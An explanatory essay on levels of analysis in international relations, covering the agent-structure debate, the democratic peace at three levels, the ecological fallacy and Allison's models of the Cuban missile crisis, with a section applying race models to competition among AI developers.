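Social scientists also argue about agents and structures. An agent is an actor who chooses, and a structure is the set of incentives and constraints within which actors choose. This debate can look like the level-of-analysis problem if one thinks of agents as small and structures as large. The philosopher Martin Hollis and the international relations scholar Steve Smith argued for something close to that view in an exchange with the political theorist Alexander Wendt.

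The exchange grew out of Hollis and Smith's *Explaining and Understanding International Relations* (1990). They took Singer's question to be whether to explain the behaviour of the international system in terms of states, or the behaviour of states in terms of the system. They then asked the same question about a state and its bureaucracies, and about a bureaucracy and the individuals in it, so the unit in each debate becomes the system in the next. At every stage, a "top-down" account explains the parts by the whole, and a "bottom-up" account explains the whole by its parts. In the debate about bureaucracies, for example, a top-down account treats the state as a single agent that responds rationally to its situation, while a bottom-up account treats the state's behaviour as the result of bargaining between agencies.

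Wendt reviewed the book in *Bridging the theory/meta-theory gap in international relations* (1991), and Hollis and Smith replied the same year in *Beware of Gurus* (1991). They warned that nobody can solve the agent-structure problem by deciding how much of each to include, since the two don't blend easily in any proportions. Wendt answered in *Levels of analysis vs. agents and structures* (1992) that they had reduced the agent-structure problem to one of levels. He wanted to reserve talk of levels for questions about what drives actors whose character the researcher takes as given. He thought the agent-structure debate should address what gives actors that character.

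Hollis and Smith's own summary of Singer's question is a good argument for Wendt's side. Explaining the system by its states and explaining states by their system answer different questions, because they explain different things, so the two explanations could both be true.

Size doesn't separate agents from structures either. A government is an agent when it negotiates with other governments, but to its own officials it is a structure that sets rules and incentives. A structure can also connect two people on the same level. Nobody can be a creditor without a debtor, and their relationship gives each a role and some reasons to act, although neither is part of the other.

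Wendt's distinction also shows how easily a theorist can explain what states do without explaining why they want what they want. Waltz did this openly in 1979, when he assumed that states seek to ensure their survival and called the assumption "a radical simplification".

Hollis and Smith made their best argument in a second reply, *Structure and action* (1992). We learn very little from calling a state self-interested until someone specifies its interests, and the system may supply them. States can also help form their own interests, as long as the system's demands shape how they do it. If this argument is right, a top-down account can cover what actors are as well as what they do, and Wendt needs another reason to keep questions about their character out of the debate about levels.

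Ray reports the political scientist Wade Huntley's reading of Immanuel Kant, which fits this argument well. Huntley argues that, for Kant, competition between states pushes rulers towards republican government because republics are better at mobilising their societies' resources. On this account, pressure from the international system changes a state's form of government as well as its decisions.

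Hollis and Smith seem right that a system could shape what states are and what they want. They are less convincing when they say that Waltz offers a powerful explanation of this kind. Waltz did think that competition and socialisation make states more alike, but he started from the assumption that states want to survive. Wendt also has a good reply to the Kant example. The example explains why a state has a particular constitution, while a historian of 1914 may want to know why a state with that constitution went to war. Both questions are about the same entity, but the first is about its character and the second is about something it did.

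The contrast between agents and structures can raise questions about levels, but it is different from the contrast between one level and another. A researcher who calls a cause structural means that it works through incentives or constraints, but she still has to say whose they are and at what scale they arise. The same is true of someone who lists an AI risk as structural.

### Two questions for a list of causes

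For any list of causes, we can ask whether the entries explain the same thing and at what scale each cause operates. The table applies both questions to five entries that might appear in a textbook under "causes of the First World War".

| Entry | What it helps explain | Scale of the cause |
|---|---|---|
| The Kaiser's impulsiveness | Germany's decision to go to war | Individual |
| Weak civilian control over German generals | Germany's decision to go to war | State |
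| Russia's growing strength relative to Germany | Germany's decision to go to war | Dyad |
| The Tsar's willingness to give way to his generals | Russia's decision to mobilise | Individual |
| Europe's network of alliances | The spread of the war to many countries | System |

The three entries about Germany's decision describe causes at different scales, but a historian can combine them in one account and argue about which mattered most. She should still ask how they are connected. Weak civilian control may partly explain why the Kaiser's impulsiveness did so much damage, and if she treats the two as independent causes, she will count some of their influence twice.

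The entries about the Kaiser and the Tsar explain decisions by different governments, although they look easier to combine because each is about one man's character. A historian who wants to know which ruler did more to cause the war first has to show how the two decisions interacted. Mixing scales is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a list to have Singer's fault.

An author could repair the list by choosing one outcome, such as the outbreak of a general European war, and tracing how each entry contributed to it. For the Kaiser's impulsiveness, she would have to explain how his character led to Germany's decision, and then how that decision led to a war among many states. The second step is the kind of translation Singer asked for. This step might be fairly easy here, because historians know a lot about how each government responded to the others in July and August 1914.

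Even when all the causes on the list led to the same outcome, the scale of each cause matters because it affects who could have removed that cause. Germany could have put its generals under civilian control by changing its own constitution, but it couldn't have dissolved the alliance between France and Russia that way.

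## Carrying a finding from one level to another

Research on democracy and war shows what it takes to translate a finding from one level to another, as Singer demanded. Political scientists have asked whether democracy is associated with peace for single states, pairs of states and the whole international system, and got different answers. Two researchers later worked out a rule that connects the levels. Their rule shows which conclusions follow from the findings and which need an extra assumption.

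### Democracy and war at three levels

In *Regime Types and International Conflict, 1816-1976*, Maoz and Abdolali (1989) looked for effects of democracy at each level. They used data on wars and on militarised disputes, meaning confrontations in which at least one state threatens, displays or uses military force against another.

One study found no relationship between a single state's type of government and how often it got into conflict. But when it looked at pairs of states, it found that democracies rarely clashed and never went to war with each other. According to Ray (1998), in *Does Democracy Cause Peace?*, the study examined virtually every pair of states in every year, for a total of 271,904 observations. Although wars and democracies were both rare, there were still significantly fewer wars between democracies than expected by chance.

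The results for the whole system were mixed. When democratic pairs made up a larger share of all pairs, fewer wars began and a smaller share of disputes escalated to war. But Ray's 2001 article quotes Maoz and Abdolali as also finding more disputes when the share of democracies was higher.

The claim that democracies never fight each other depends partly on definitions. *Peace and Democracy* (Gleditsch, 2008), an encyclopedia article, discusses the awkward cases, including the First World War. Some scholars have argued that Germany was largely democratic in 1914, which would make its war with Britain and France a war between democracies. But the emperor had special powers over foreign and defence policy, which is one reason Germany scores as less democratic than its main Western opponents in the standard data.

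Many people found it paradoxical that democracies could avoid fighting each other and still fight as much as other states. The two findings are compatible if democracies fight autocracies more often than autocracies fight one another. ("Autocracy" here means any state that isn't a democracy.)

Ray points out that some inferences between levels are valid. If democracies never started wars, it would follow that they never started one with another democracy. But if they start as many wars as other states, we can't infer how often they start wars with each other, because an average over all opponents can include a rate of zero for one kind of opponent.

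### From pairs to the system

*Peace and Democracy: Three Levels of Analysis* (Gleditsch and Hegre, 1997) shows that even if democracies don't fight each other, a world with more of them won't necessarily have fewer wars. If the usual findings about pairs of states and single states are both right, war should become more common as democracy begins to spread, and only later decline. According to Gleditsch and Hegre, most scholars had taken for granted that more democracies would mean fewer wars in the system as a whole.

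The reason is easiest to see in a small system. Ten autocracies make 45 pairs, all of them autocratic. If one state becomes a democracy, nine of those pairs become mixed and none become democratic. If mixed pairs are the most likely to fight, war becomes more likely. Now suppose five of the ten states are already democracies and a sixth becomes one. Democratic pairs rise from 10 to 15, while mixed pairs fall from 25 to 24 and autocratic pairs from 10 to 6, so war becomes less likely.

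For a large system, let p be the share of states that are democracies. If we pick two states at random, the chance that both are democracies is p², the chance that both are autocracies is (1 − p)², and the chance of a mixed pair is 2p(1 − p). Suppose that two democracies never fight, two autocracies fight at rate a, and a mixed pair fights at rate m. The average rate of war per pair is then

W = 2p(1 − p)m + (1 − p)²a

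The table shows the results if mixed pairs are half as likely again to fight as autocratic ones, so that m = 1.5a.

| Share of democracies | Mixed pairs | Autocratic pairs | War per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 100% | 1.000a |
| 25% | 37.5% | 56.25% | 1.125a |
| 50% | 50% | 25% | 1.000a |
| 75% | 37.5% | 6.25% | 0.625a |
| 100% | 0% | 0% | 0 |

The amount of war rises by an eighth as the share of democracies grows from zero to a quarter, returns to its starting level when half of states are democracies, and falls to zero when all are. It changes only because the mix of pairs changes, since each kind of pair fights at the same rate throughout.

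The same assumptions also give war rates for single states. A democracy fights only autocracies, so its average rate of war with a randomly chosen opponent is (1 − p)m. For an autocracy, the rate is pm + (1 − p)a. When p is 0.25 and m is 1.5a, both rates are 1.125a, so democracies and autocracies are equally warlike at the same value of p at which war in the system peaks.

When one autocracy becomes a democracy, the total amount of war changes by the difference between how much a democracy fights and how much an autocracy fights. The total rises if democracies fight more and falls if they fight less. So in a large system, it always peaks where democracies and autocracies fight the same amount, at p = (m − a)/(2m − a).

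We can also run the calculation backwards, as Gleditsch and Hegre's argument requires. If democracies and autocracies are equally warlike, m must equal a(1 − p)/(1 − 2p). This is larger than a whenever p is between zero and a half. It is 1.5a if a quarter of states are democracies and 3a if two-fifths are. If most states are democracies, no value of m can make democracies as warlike as autocracies, because democracies have too few autocracies to fight.

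If the rates for pairs stay fixed, "democracies fight as much as other states" therefore can't be a permanent fact about democracies. At p = 0.5 in the example, a democracy fights at a rate of 0.75a and an autocracy at 1.25a. A researcher who studied only that period would report that democracies are much more peaceful than autocracies, and one who studied a period with few democracies would report the opposite. Their findings about single states would differ only because the system around those states had changed.

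The formula also puts the peak below one half, however large m is. Gleditsch wrote at the end of 2006 that well over half of all independent countries had reasonably democratic political systems. If the assumptions hold, the world had by then passed the point where more democracy means more war.

The initial rise happens only if mixed pairs fight more than autocratic ones. If the two rates are equal (m = a), the formula reduces to (1 − p²)a, which falls from the start. Someone who knows only that democracies never fight each other therefore can't say whether a few more of them would make war more or less common. They would also need the rate for mixed pairs, which researchers can estimate but may get wrong.

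### Testing the curve

Gleditsch and Hegre offered some preliminary evidence of a rise and fall in the historical record. Later results conflicted. In *Costs and Demands*, Senese (1997) found that a higher share of democracies might increase conflict in the system, contrary to his expectations. In *Evolution in Democracy-War Dynamics*, Mitchell, Gates and Hegre (1999) found that democratisation reduced the amount of war and that this effect grew stronger over time.

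Those two results could come from opposite sides of the same hump, but the second is a weak test of whether the hump exists. Mitchell and her co-authors used a Kalman filter, a statistical technique that lets the strength of a relationship vary over time. Ray notes that they acknowledged that using it here makes a positive relationship between democracy and war hard to detect. They could therefore easily have missed an early rise.

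They also found that war tends to spread democracy. Democracies win wars more often than other states do, and states that lose often change their form of government. Germany and Japan after 1945 are the classic cases. The presence of many democracies and little fighting after a great war therefore doesn't show that the democracies caused the peace, since the war may have produced both.

Crescenzi and Enterline (1999), in *Ripples from the Waves?*, found that the strength and direction of the relationship varied by region and period between 1816 and 1992. They thought research on regions was more promising than research on the whole world. Ray adds that they had to make many choices they admitted were essentially arbitrary, such as which states belong to a region and how democratic a state must be to count as a democracy. Other choices might have given different results.

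The regional point is sound because most wars are between neighbours. The formula treats every pair as equally able to fight, so it counts Paraguay and Nepal the same as France and Germany. A single new democracy in a region of autocracies may face the full early rise even if most of the world is democratic. Gleditsch made this argument about the Middle East, where he thought more democratic governments might provoke new wars, but he expected further democratisation in Europe to reduce war there.

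Ray reports a 2001 study by Zeev Maoz, who counted only "networked" democracies, meaning those that interact with each other, for example because they share a region. As their share grew, the number of disputes and wars fell. Gleditsch compared the share of democracies with the share of countries at war from 1816 to 2002 and found what he called tentative support for the idea that war first becomes more common and then less common as democracy spreads.

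This evidence doesn't settle the matter. With m = 1.5a, the predicted rise is only an eighth, which would be hard to detect in a record where one world war can involve dozens of states. Coalition wars are also a problem, because if ten democracies join a war against one autocracy, a single quarrel counts as ten mixed pairs at war. Gleditsch says that democracies often enter wars through their alliances after others have started them, and that many suffer only minor losses. The Netherlands, for example, lost about a hundred people in the Korean War. A count of participants gives the Dutch and the Koreans equal weight, so any rate for mixed pairs based on it will partly measure who had allies.

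### What the totals hide

Ray's main objection applies to every study that tries to explain the total amount of conflict in a system. These studies start with a theory about how democracies differ from autocracies, but then use totals that don't show who did what to whom.

A finding that holds at one level can be badly wrong when carried to another. Suppose a system of ten states has three democracies in an earlier period and six in a later one.

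| Kind of pair | Earlier pairs | Earlier disputes | Later pairs | Later disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two democracies | 3 | 0 | 15 | 3 |
| Mixed | 21 | 6 | 24 | 6 |
| Two autocracies | 21 | 10 | 6 | 1 |
| All pairs | 45 | 16 | 45 | 10 |

Total disputes fell from 16 to 10 as the number of democracies doubled, even though democracies began to have disputes with each other. They had none in the earlier period and one for every five pairs in the later one. Among autocracies, disputes per pair fell from about 48% to 17%. The drop in the total therefore does not support the theory that democracies keep the peace with each other.

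Ray suggests why something like this could happen. As autocracies become rarer, democracies lose the common threat that kept them together, while the outnumbered autocracies have more reason to avoid fighting each other.

Gleditsch and Hegre's method would not reveal the change here. Someone who applied the earlier period's rates to the later period would predict about 9.7 disputes. The actual number is 10, so the prediction would look excellent even though two of its three rates were badly wrong.

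The rate for mixed pairs also doesn't show which side starts the wars. It would be the same whether the democracies started all of them or the autocracies did. Ray compares this to studying "crime involvement" without distinguishing criminals from victims. He recommends treating each pair as two cases, one for what state A does to state B and one for what B does to A.

When he did this for wars from 1816 to 1992, he found that autocracies started wars with other autocracies more often than with democracies, and that democracies were about as likely as autocracies to start wars with autocracies. So in a mixed pair, the democracy is about as likely to start a war as an autocracy would be in its place, while the autocracy is less likely to start one than if it faced another autocracy. That would put m close to a, or even below it, and the curve's early rise in war would mostly disappear.

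Ray called these figures preliminary, and a difference that isn't statistically significant may still be real. In 2008, Gleditsch still described mixed pairs as the most warlike. Ray and Gleditsch disagree about the one number that determines whether spreading democracy initially leads to more war, and we can't settle this by comparing totals.

Ray goes further and says that even a fairly sophisticated inference from pairs can't close the gap between the levels. This seems too strong. The derivation is valid if the rates stay fixed, and his examples are reasons to doubt that they do. Researchers could use his two-way records to estimate the rates separately for each period and put the new rates into the formula. He is more convincing when he argues that if simple addition always predicted what happens in the system, studying the system separately would teach us nothing new.

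### The same mistake in the other direction

W. S. Robinson's 1950 article, which Moul connected with Singer's problem, is about the reverse inference, from groups to the people in them. Using the 1930 United States census, Robinson found that states with a larger share of foreign-born residents tended to have less illiteracy. The correlation was about −0.5, on a scale from −1 to +1 where 0 means no linear relationship. Among individuals, it was about +0.1, so people born abroad were slightly more likely to be illiterate. Immigrants had tended to settle in states where the native-born population was relatively literate.

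Someone who saw only the figures for states might have concluded that immigrants read better than natives. Social scientists call this mistake the ecological fallacy. "Ecological" here refers to data about areas or groups rather than to nature.

The formula for war can lead to the same mistake. As the share of democracies rises from zero to a quarter of states, war rises by an eighth. A reader who saw only those totals might conclude that democracies are especially likely to fight each other, although in this model they never do.

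Inference from the system to its parts is usually harder than inference from the parts to the system. If we know the rate for each kind of pair and the number of pairs of each kind, we can calculate the total. But many sets of rates can produce the same total. Suppose half of all states are democracies, so that a quarter of pairs are democratic, half are mixed and a quarter are autocratic. If the average rate of war per pair is 1, democratic pairs might never fight, while mixed pairs fight at a rate of 1.5 and autocratic pairs at 1. But rates of 2 for democratic pairs, 0.5 for mixed pairs and 1 for autocratic pairs would give the same average.

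### From one AI developer to a race among several

Similarly, when an AI company makes its system safer, the world doesn't necessarily become safer too. Part of the reason is arithmetic, as it was with pairs of states. Suppose five companies each have an independent 2% chance of causing a disaster. The chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 9.6%. A new safety tool then halves the risk at each company, but it also makes the business easier to enter, and the number of companies grows to 20, each with a 1% risk. The chance of at least one disaster nearly doubles, to 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18.2%.

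Gleditsch and Hegre's formula for war held the behaviour of each kind of pair fixed, while economists who model races let the competitors change how careful they are. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the pressure behind these models, which is that a company delaying a release for more testing may lose customers to a less cautious rival. The number of companies can also affect how each behaves. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues in which splitting up an industry shifts its fixed pool of resources towards speed.

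One of the best-known race models comes from Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), and *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates and extends it. Here is a version with two developers who know each other's abilities:

- Each developer has some level of capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1.
- A developer's performance is its capability minus its safety level, so every bit of caution slows it down. The one with the higher performance wins.
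- The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI does not cause a disaster.
- If there is no disaster, the winner gets a payoff of 1 and the loser gets 1 − e, where e measures how much the developers mind losing to each other. If there is a disaster, both get 0.

Suppose the leader's capability is 0.2 higher than its rival's, and e is 0.5. If the leader chooses a safety level of s, the rival can win only by choosing a level just below s − 0.2. Its expected payoff is then about s − 0.2, because that is its chance of avoiding disaster. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is 0.5s. The rival does better by undercutting when s − 0.2 is greater than 0.5s, which is true when s is greater than 0.4.

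So the leader can't keep its safety above 0.4 without giving its rival a reason to undercut it. If the leader chooses 0.4 and the rival 0.2, neither can do better by changing its own choice, which makes this an equilibrium. (I'm assuming the leader wins a tie.) The risk of disaster is 60%. There are other equilibria, but this is the safest. In general, the leader can sustain a safety level equal to its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1, so a bigger lead or less hostility makes the race safer.

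Now suppose researchers give both developers a tool that adds 0.1 to the safety of any system without reducing its performance. If neither developer changed its behaviour, the leader's total safety would be 0.5 and the risk of disaster would fall to 50%. But the rival would now have a reason to undercut the leader on safety, because it could win with a total safety of almost 0.3, while losing would be worth only 0.25 (half of 0.5). In the new equilibrium, each developer cuts its own safety effort by 0.1, so the leader's total safety returns to 0.4 and the risk to 60%.

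The next table gives the safest equilibrium for tools of different strengths.

| Safety added by the tool | Leader's own safety effort | Leader's total safety | Risk of disaster | Risk if nobody changed behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 60% | 60% |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 60% | 50% |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 60% | 40% |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 50% | 30% |

The first 0.2 of safety that the tool provides has no net benefit, because the developers cut their own safety effort by the same amount to move faster. Neither gains on the other, since both speed up equally. A stronger tool begins to help only because the rival has by then no safety effort left to cut.

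A tool that halved the performance lost for each unit of safety, rather than adding safety without reducing performance, would work much better. The leader's advantage of 0.2 would then make up for a gap of 0.4 in safety, so the rival would undercut only when s − 0.4 is greater than 0.5s. The leader could keep its safety at 0.8, and the risk would fall from 60% to 20%. Both tools would look like progress to an engineer who tested one system at a time. To predict their effect on the race, she would also need to know how they change the trade-off between safety and performance.

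Robert Trager, Allan Dafoe and their co-authors studied this trade-off in an August 2022 working paper, *Welfare Implications of Safety-Performance Tradeoffs in AI Safety Research*. GovAI's *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* lets people explore what happens when everyone learns to make AI systems safer at little cost. *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* concludes that technical safety research alone may not be enough and people also need to think about how to deploy and govern it.

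Other models give different reasons why helping developers may or may not reduce the total risk. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, found that the effect of cheaper computing power depends on whether safety or performance improves faster as developers use more of it. They also found that, in many versions of their model, a subsidy does more good if it goes to the developer who cares less about safety, because the more careful one won't give up as much safety to compete anyway. A funder who judged each developer separately would probably subsidize the careful one instead.

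The Armstrong model assumes an extreme case, in which the slightest lead in performance decides the race. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, modelled races between states and found that they are usually more dangerous when small leads matter more. If a company that comes second can still sell its product, it has less to gain from cutting corners on safety. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, found that when competitors are only moderately hostile, the one that is behind doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up.

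### When a smaller hazard leads to more risk

Safer technology can increase total risk. Suppose two companies compete for a prize worth 100. If both are careful, each has an even chance of winning, for an expected payoff of 50. If one cuts corners while its rival is careful, it is certain to win unless it causes a disaster, which would leave both with nothing.

If the chance of disaster is 60%, cutting corners is worth 40. Neither company wants to be the first to do it, so both can stay careful and the risk is zero. Then safer technology lowers the chance of disaster to 40%. Cutting corners is now worth 60, so each company does it if the other is careful. Each also cuts corners if the other does, because a careful company would certainly lose, while an even chance of winning is still worth 30. The risk of disaster has risen from zero to 40% because the technology became safer, and both companies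 are worse off.

A more elaborate model has the same feature. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop AI, from a complete pause to full speed. When the hazard is high, holding back is an equilibrium and racing isn't. At intermediate levels, both are equilibria. When the hazard is low enough, racing is the only outcome, given a further condition on how much the firms discount the future. Faster safety research makes holding back easier to sustain, but under one version of the assumptions, a race remains possible even if safety research advances almost as fast as AI.

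Experiments can help show whether people respond to a smaller hazard in this way. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports one in which two players in a simple race game repeatedly choose between safe development, which moves them forward by 1, and unsafe development, which moves them forward by 1.5 but adds to their own risk of failure. If players mainly weighed the extra speed against the danger, a lower risk would make them choose unsafe development more often.

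The people in the experiment behaved differently. Their unsafe choices depended mainly on how the race was going, and less on the level of risk or their own attitudes to risk. If real developers were like them, a safer technology might do more good than the race models suggest, because developers wouldn't respond to it by becoming reckless. They might still cut corners whenever they fell behind. But the experiment was an idealised game, and an AI company has lawyers, investors and a reputation to consider.

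The race models' results follow from assumptions, not from measurements of real developers. I chose the numbers behind the 60% risk in the Armstrong example to make the arithmetic easy, so it isn't an estimate of real risk. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that competition doesn't always reduce safety, because liability, coordination and customers' demand for reliable products can push developers to be safer. Researchers on democracy and war could check their assumptions against a long record of real conflicts. To check the race models in the same way, AI researchers would need to know how much testing each developer did before and after it got a new safety tool, and whether it did less when a rival was close behind.

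## The individual and bureaucratic levels added later

The race models treat each AI developer as a single player with one set of goals, and theories of the international system usually treat governments the same way. Sidney Verba, co-editor of the 1961 collection that carried Singer's article, asked when that simplification is safe. In principle, all action in the international system consists of what individuals do, but individual attitudes alone cannot explain international relations, and adding individuals makes a model more complicated. Verba (1961), in *Assumptions of Rationality and Non-Rationality in Models of the International System*, suggested that a model can leave out individual decision-making if individual decisions have little effect on nations' behaviour, or if their effect varies randomly across the events in question.

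Suppose half of all leaders are hot-headed and escalate 50% of their crises, while the other half are cautious and escalate 10%. A researcher who ignores temperament and assumes a rate of 30% will predict 60 escalations in 200 crises, which should be about right. But the 30% rate will be wrong for every crisis, because the true chance is always either 50% or 10%.

She has a bigger problem if temperament isn't random. Suppose 80% of leaders in rising powers are hot-headed, compared with 20% elsewhere. Rising powers will escalate 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 10 = 42% of their crises, and other states 18%. She would correctly report that rising powers are more dangerous, but she would not discover that a cautious leader of a rising power is no more dangerous than a cautious leader anywhere else.

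Verba thought that the quirks of ordinary citizens have no discernible effect on policy, but that those of a small foreign policy elite might affect it greatly. His second condition is therefore hard to meet when a dozen officials settle a crisis in a week.

Most and Starr (1984), in *International Relations Theory, Foreign Policy Substitutability, and “Nice” Laws*, gave a different reason for including decision-makers. A threat leads to a policy only if somebody notices it and acts, so they held that an explanation must include decision-makers even when they all see the threat alike and make no statistical difference. This is compatible with Verba's view, because a researcher can state as a premise that leaders perceive threats accurately and then measure only the threats.

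### Longer lists of levels

James Rosenau, an American political scientist, proposed five sets of variables in *Pre-Theories and Theories of Foreign Policy* (1966). Individual variables are the traits that distinguish one leader from another. Role variables are the demands of an office on anyone who holds it. Governmental variables concern the structure of the government, societal variables include national unity and industrialisation, and systemic variables come from outside the country.

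Separating the individual from the role was probably the most useful addition. If a defence minister asks for more weapons, we can't tell whether she is unusually fearful or just doing what defence ministers do. Comparing her with her predecessors and successors would help, as would looking at what she said before she took the job.

Rosenau thought a theory should rank the factors as well as list them. He expected the ranking to depend on whether a state is large or small, economically developed or underdeveloped, and politically open or closed, which gives eight types of state. For a large, developed, open state such as the United States, he ranked role factors first and individual factors last. For a small, underdeveloped, closed state such as Ghana at the time, he ranked individual factors first and systemic factors second. He reasoned that established institutions constrain a leader and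 that a small state has less protection from outside pressure.

These rankings were conjectures for others to test, and they were unusual. Most and Starr complained that researchers usually began by looking for laws that hold for all states, and named Rosenau among the exceptions. Even a correct ranking would describe a type of state on average, so it would not show that individual variables came last in a particular American decision.

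In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), the political scientist Robert Jervis used four levels: the decision-maker, the bureaucracy, domestic politics and the international environment. He discussed Arnold Wolfers's image of a house on fire, where everyone runs for the exits and an observer can predict their behaviour without knowing their personalities. If international pressure is that strong, different leaders should behave alike in similar circumstances. If they behave differently because they hold different beliefs about the world, a researcher has to study those beliefs. If bureaucracy matters most, officials' views should depend on their jobs, and if domestic politics matters most, states with different political systems should react differently to the same situation.

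### The missile crisis, explained three times

The best-known study at the bureaucratic level is by Graham Allison, a political scientist at Harvard, who published it as an article in 1969 and expanded it into a book in 1971. *Essence of Decision* examines the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, which began when an American spy plane photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites in Cuba. President John F. Kennedy spent a week discussing the missiles with a group of advisers, the ExCom, then announced a naval blockade to stop more weapons from arriving. The Soviet Union eventually withdrew the missiles.

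Allison (1969), in *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, explained the blockade three times, each time with a different model. He chose the case partly because it should have suited the standard model, in which a government acts like one rational person. A small group was making one decision under an extreme threat, so anything the standard model missed here would probably matter elsewhere.

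Allison illustrated the models with a chess game shown on a screen, where the viewer can't see who moves the pieces. A viewer would first assume that one player was trying to win. After several games, she might suspect that a loose alliance of organisations was moving separate sets of pieces by fixed routines, or that several players with different aims were bargaining over each move.

| Model | What a government's action is | What the analyst asks |
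|---|---|---|
| I. Rational policy | A choice by a unified state | What goal made this the best option? |
| II. Organisational process | The output of organisations following routines | Which routines produced the information, the options and the execution? |
| III. Bureaucratic politics | The result of bargaining among officials | Who wanted what, and how did they prevail? |

The first account, Model I, covers six options. Doing nothing would have let the Soviet Union strengthen its position and made Kennedy's warnings worthless. Diplomacy would have been slow, and the Soviet Union could veto action at the United Nations. Approaching Fidel Castro, the Cuban leader, would have been of little use because Soviet troops controlled the missiles. An invasion would have meant fighting about 20,000 of those troops. An air strike might have missed some missiles, would have killed Russians, and would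 have looked like Japan's surprise attack on Pearl Harbor.

A blockade had drawbacks too, since it did nothing directly about the missiles already in Cuba. But it was firm without being an immediate attack, and it left the next move to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. It also took place in the Caribbean, where the United States was much stronger and could add non-nuclear pressure. On this account, the United States chose the blockade because it best served American goals.

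Allison pointed out that an imaginative analyst can always find some rationale for what a government did. If Kennedy had bombed the missile sites in Cuba, the analyst could have said that only a quick strike would destroy the missiles before they were ready to fire. To test the rational actor model, she would have to say beforehand what the government wanted and which choice would count against her explanation.

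**Model II** explains why American leaders faced this choice in that particular week. On 19 September, the board in charge of American intelligence estimates had concluded that the Soviet Union would not put offensive missiles in Cuba, although some contrary evidence was already in the intelligence system. Shipping analysts had noticed two Soviet ships with large hatches riding high in the water, which suggested a bulky cargo. On 12 September a CIA agent had seen the rear of a strategic missile, but such reports took 9 to 12 days to reach Washington. A refugee's report that Castro's pilot had boasted of atomic weapons had reached Florida, along with vast numbers of inaccurate reports.

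Officials decided on 4 October to send a plane over western Cuba. The flight did not take place until ten days later, partly because the Air Force and the CIA argued over whose pilots should make it. They settled the dispute by training Air Force pilots to fly the CIA's planes.

Routines also affected the options. Most of the ExCom initially preferred a "surgical" air strike, limited to the missiles. The Air Force instead adapted an existing plan for a massive attack on Cuba, and American manuals classed the missiles as "mobile", which seemed to require extensive bombing. Someone checked only in the second week and found that moving the missiles would take six days. A limited strike then became a viable option, but Kennedy had already announced the blockade.

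The Navy had its own detailed plan for the blockade. When Kennedy ordered the ships closer to Cuba to give Khrushchev more time, the Navy complied under protest, according to published accounts. Allison doubted this. He inferred from the time and place of the first boarding that the ships had stayed on their original arc, 500 miles out, though he acknowledged that his reconstruction was somewhat speculative. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, asked the head of the Navy what he would do if a Soviet captain refused to answer questions. The admiral waved the Navy regulations at him and said it was all in there.

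Allison also applied the model to the all-or-nothing mobilisation decisions of 1914. In his view, the Tsar couldn't order a partial mobilisation because the Russian army had no procedure for one. A routine can cause harm that nobody intends, and the organisational category in some later lists of AI risks is based on the same idea.

Model III starts with American politics. Congressional elections were coming in November, and Republicans were attacking Kennedy as weak on Cuba. He had replied by denying that there were offensive weapons there and promising to act if any arrived. Allison writes that when Kennedy saw the photographs, his reaction was "He can't do that to me!" Doing nothing might have been a reasonable strategy for the United States, but it was hardly an option for Kennedy that autumn.

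Kennedy's advisers saw the missiles differently. McNamara first argued that "a missile is a missile", wherever it was launched from. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, saw an opportunity to remove Castro. Robert Kennedy feared that an air strike would make his brother another Tojo, Japan's prime minister at the time of Pearl Harbor.

By Wednesday evening, the second day of discussion, McNamara had decided on the blockade, and Robert Kennedy and Theodore Sorensen, another close adviser, had joined him. The president trusted these men most, and he was wary of some of those who favoured a strike. The blockade's supporters could also cite the Air Force's statement that it couldn't guarantee a surgical strike. Allison thought the strike might have prevailed if any one of these factors had been missing. Robert Kennedy later said that if any one of six of the fourteen people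 involved had been president, the world might have been blown up.

That remark fits badly with Rosenau's decision to rank individual variables last for a state like the United States. McNamara's position also fits badly with Allison's maxim that "where you stand depends on where you sit". The maxim works for the Joint Chiefs, but few people would have predicted that the defence secretary would play down the missiles. Allison thought the maxim most reliable for budgets and weapons purchases, and he allowed that officials also bring their own personalities and commitments to the job. This makes the model more realistic, but it also lets an analyst explain any position, by citing the official's office when the position is expected and personality when it is not.

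### One decision or several?

In a footnote, Allison says that all three models explain the actions of national governments. The models therefore have the same unit of analysis and differ mostly in where they locate the cause, so Singer's argument about translation is not a reason to keep them separate.

In practice, however, each account explains a different part of the crisis. The first explains why a blockade was better than the alternatives. The second explains when Americans found the missiles, why a limited strike seemed impossible, and how the Navy carried out its orders. The third explains why support shifted from the strike to the blockade. These explanations could all be correct, but they conflict when, for example, one historian says Kennedy rejected the strike on its merits and another says he followed the people he trusted.

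The accounts also share facts. The Air Force's mistaken estimate appears in the second account as the result of a routine and in the third as an argument that the blockade's supporters used. Someone who listed "organisational routine" and "political bargaining" as independent causes would count that estimate twice. It makes more sense to say that the routine produced the estimate and the bargaining made it influential.

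Prediction is a harder test of the models. Allison argued that Model II would have moderated American forecasts in the 1950s of a huge Soviet bomber force, because the air force was weak within the Soviet military. But he already knew when he made this argument that the forecasts had failed.

Allison made a riskier prediction about arms control. Many analysts expected the two superpowers to agree not to deploy defences against ballistic missiles. Allison thought this much less likely, since it would virtually dismantle the Soviet organisation in charge of those defences. In 1972 the two governments signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which seems to support Model I, although it let each side keep two defended sites. Allison had also suggested, using Model III, that an agreement would be easier to reach if it didn't take too much power away from important officials.

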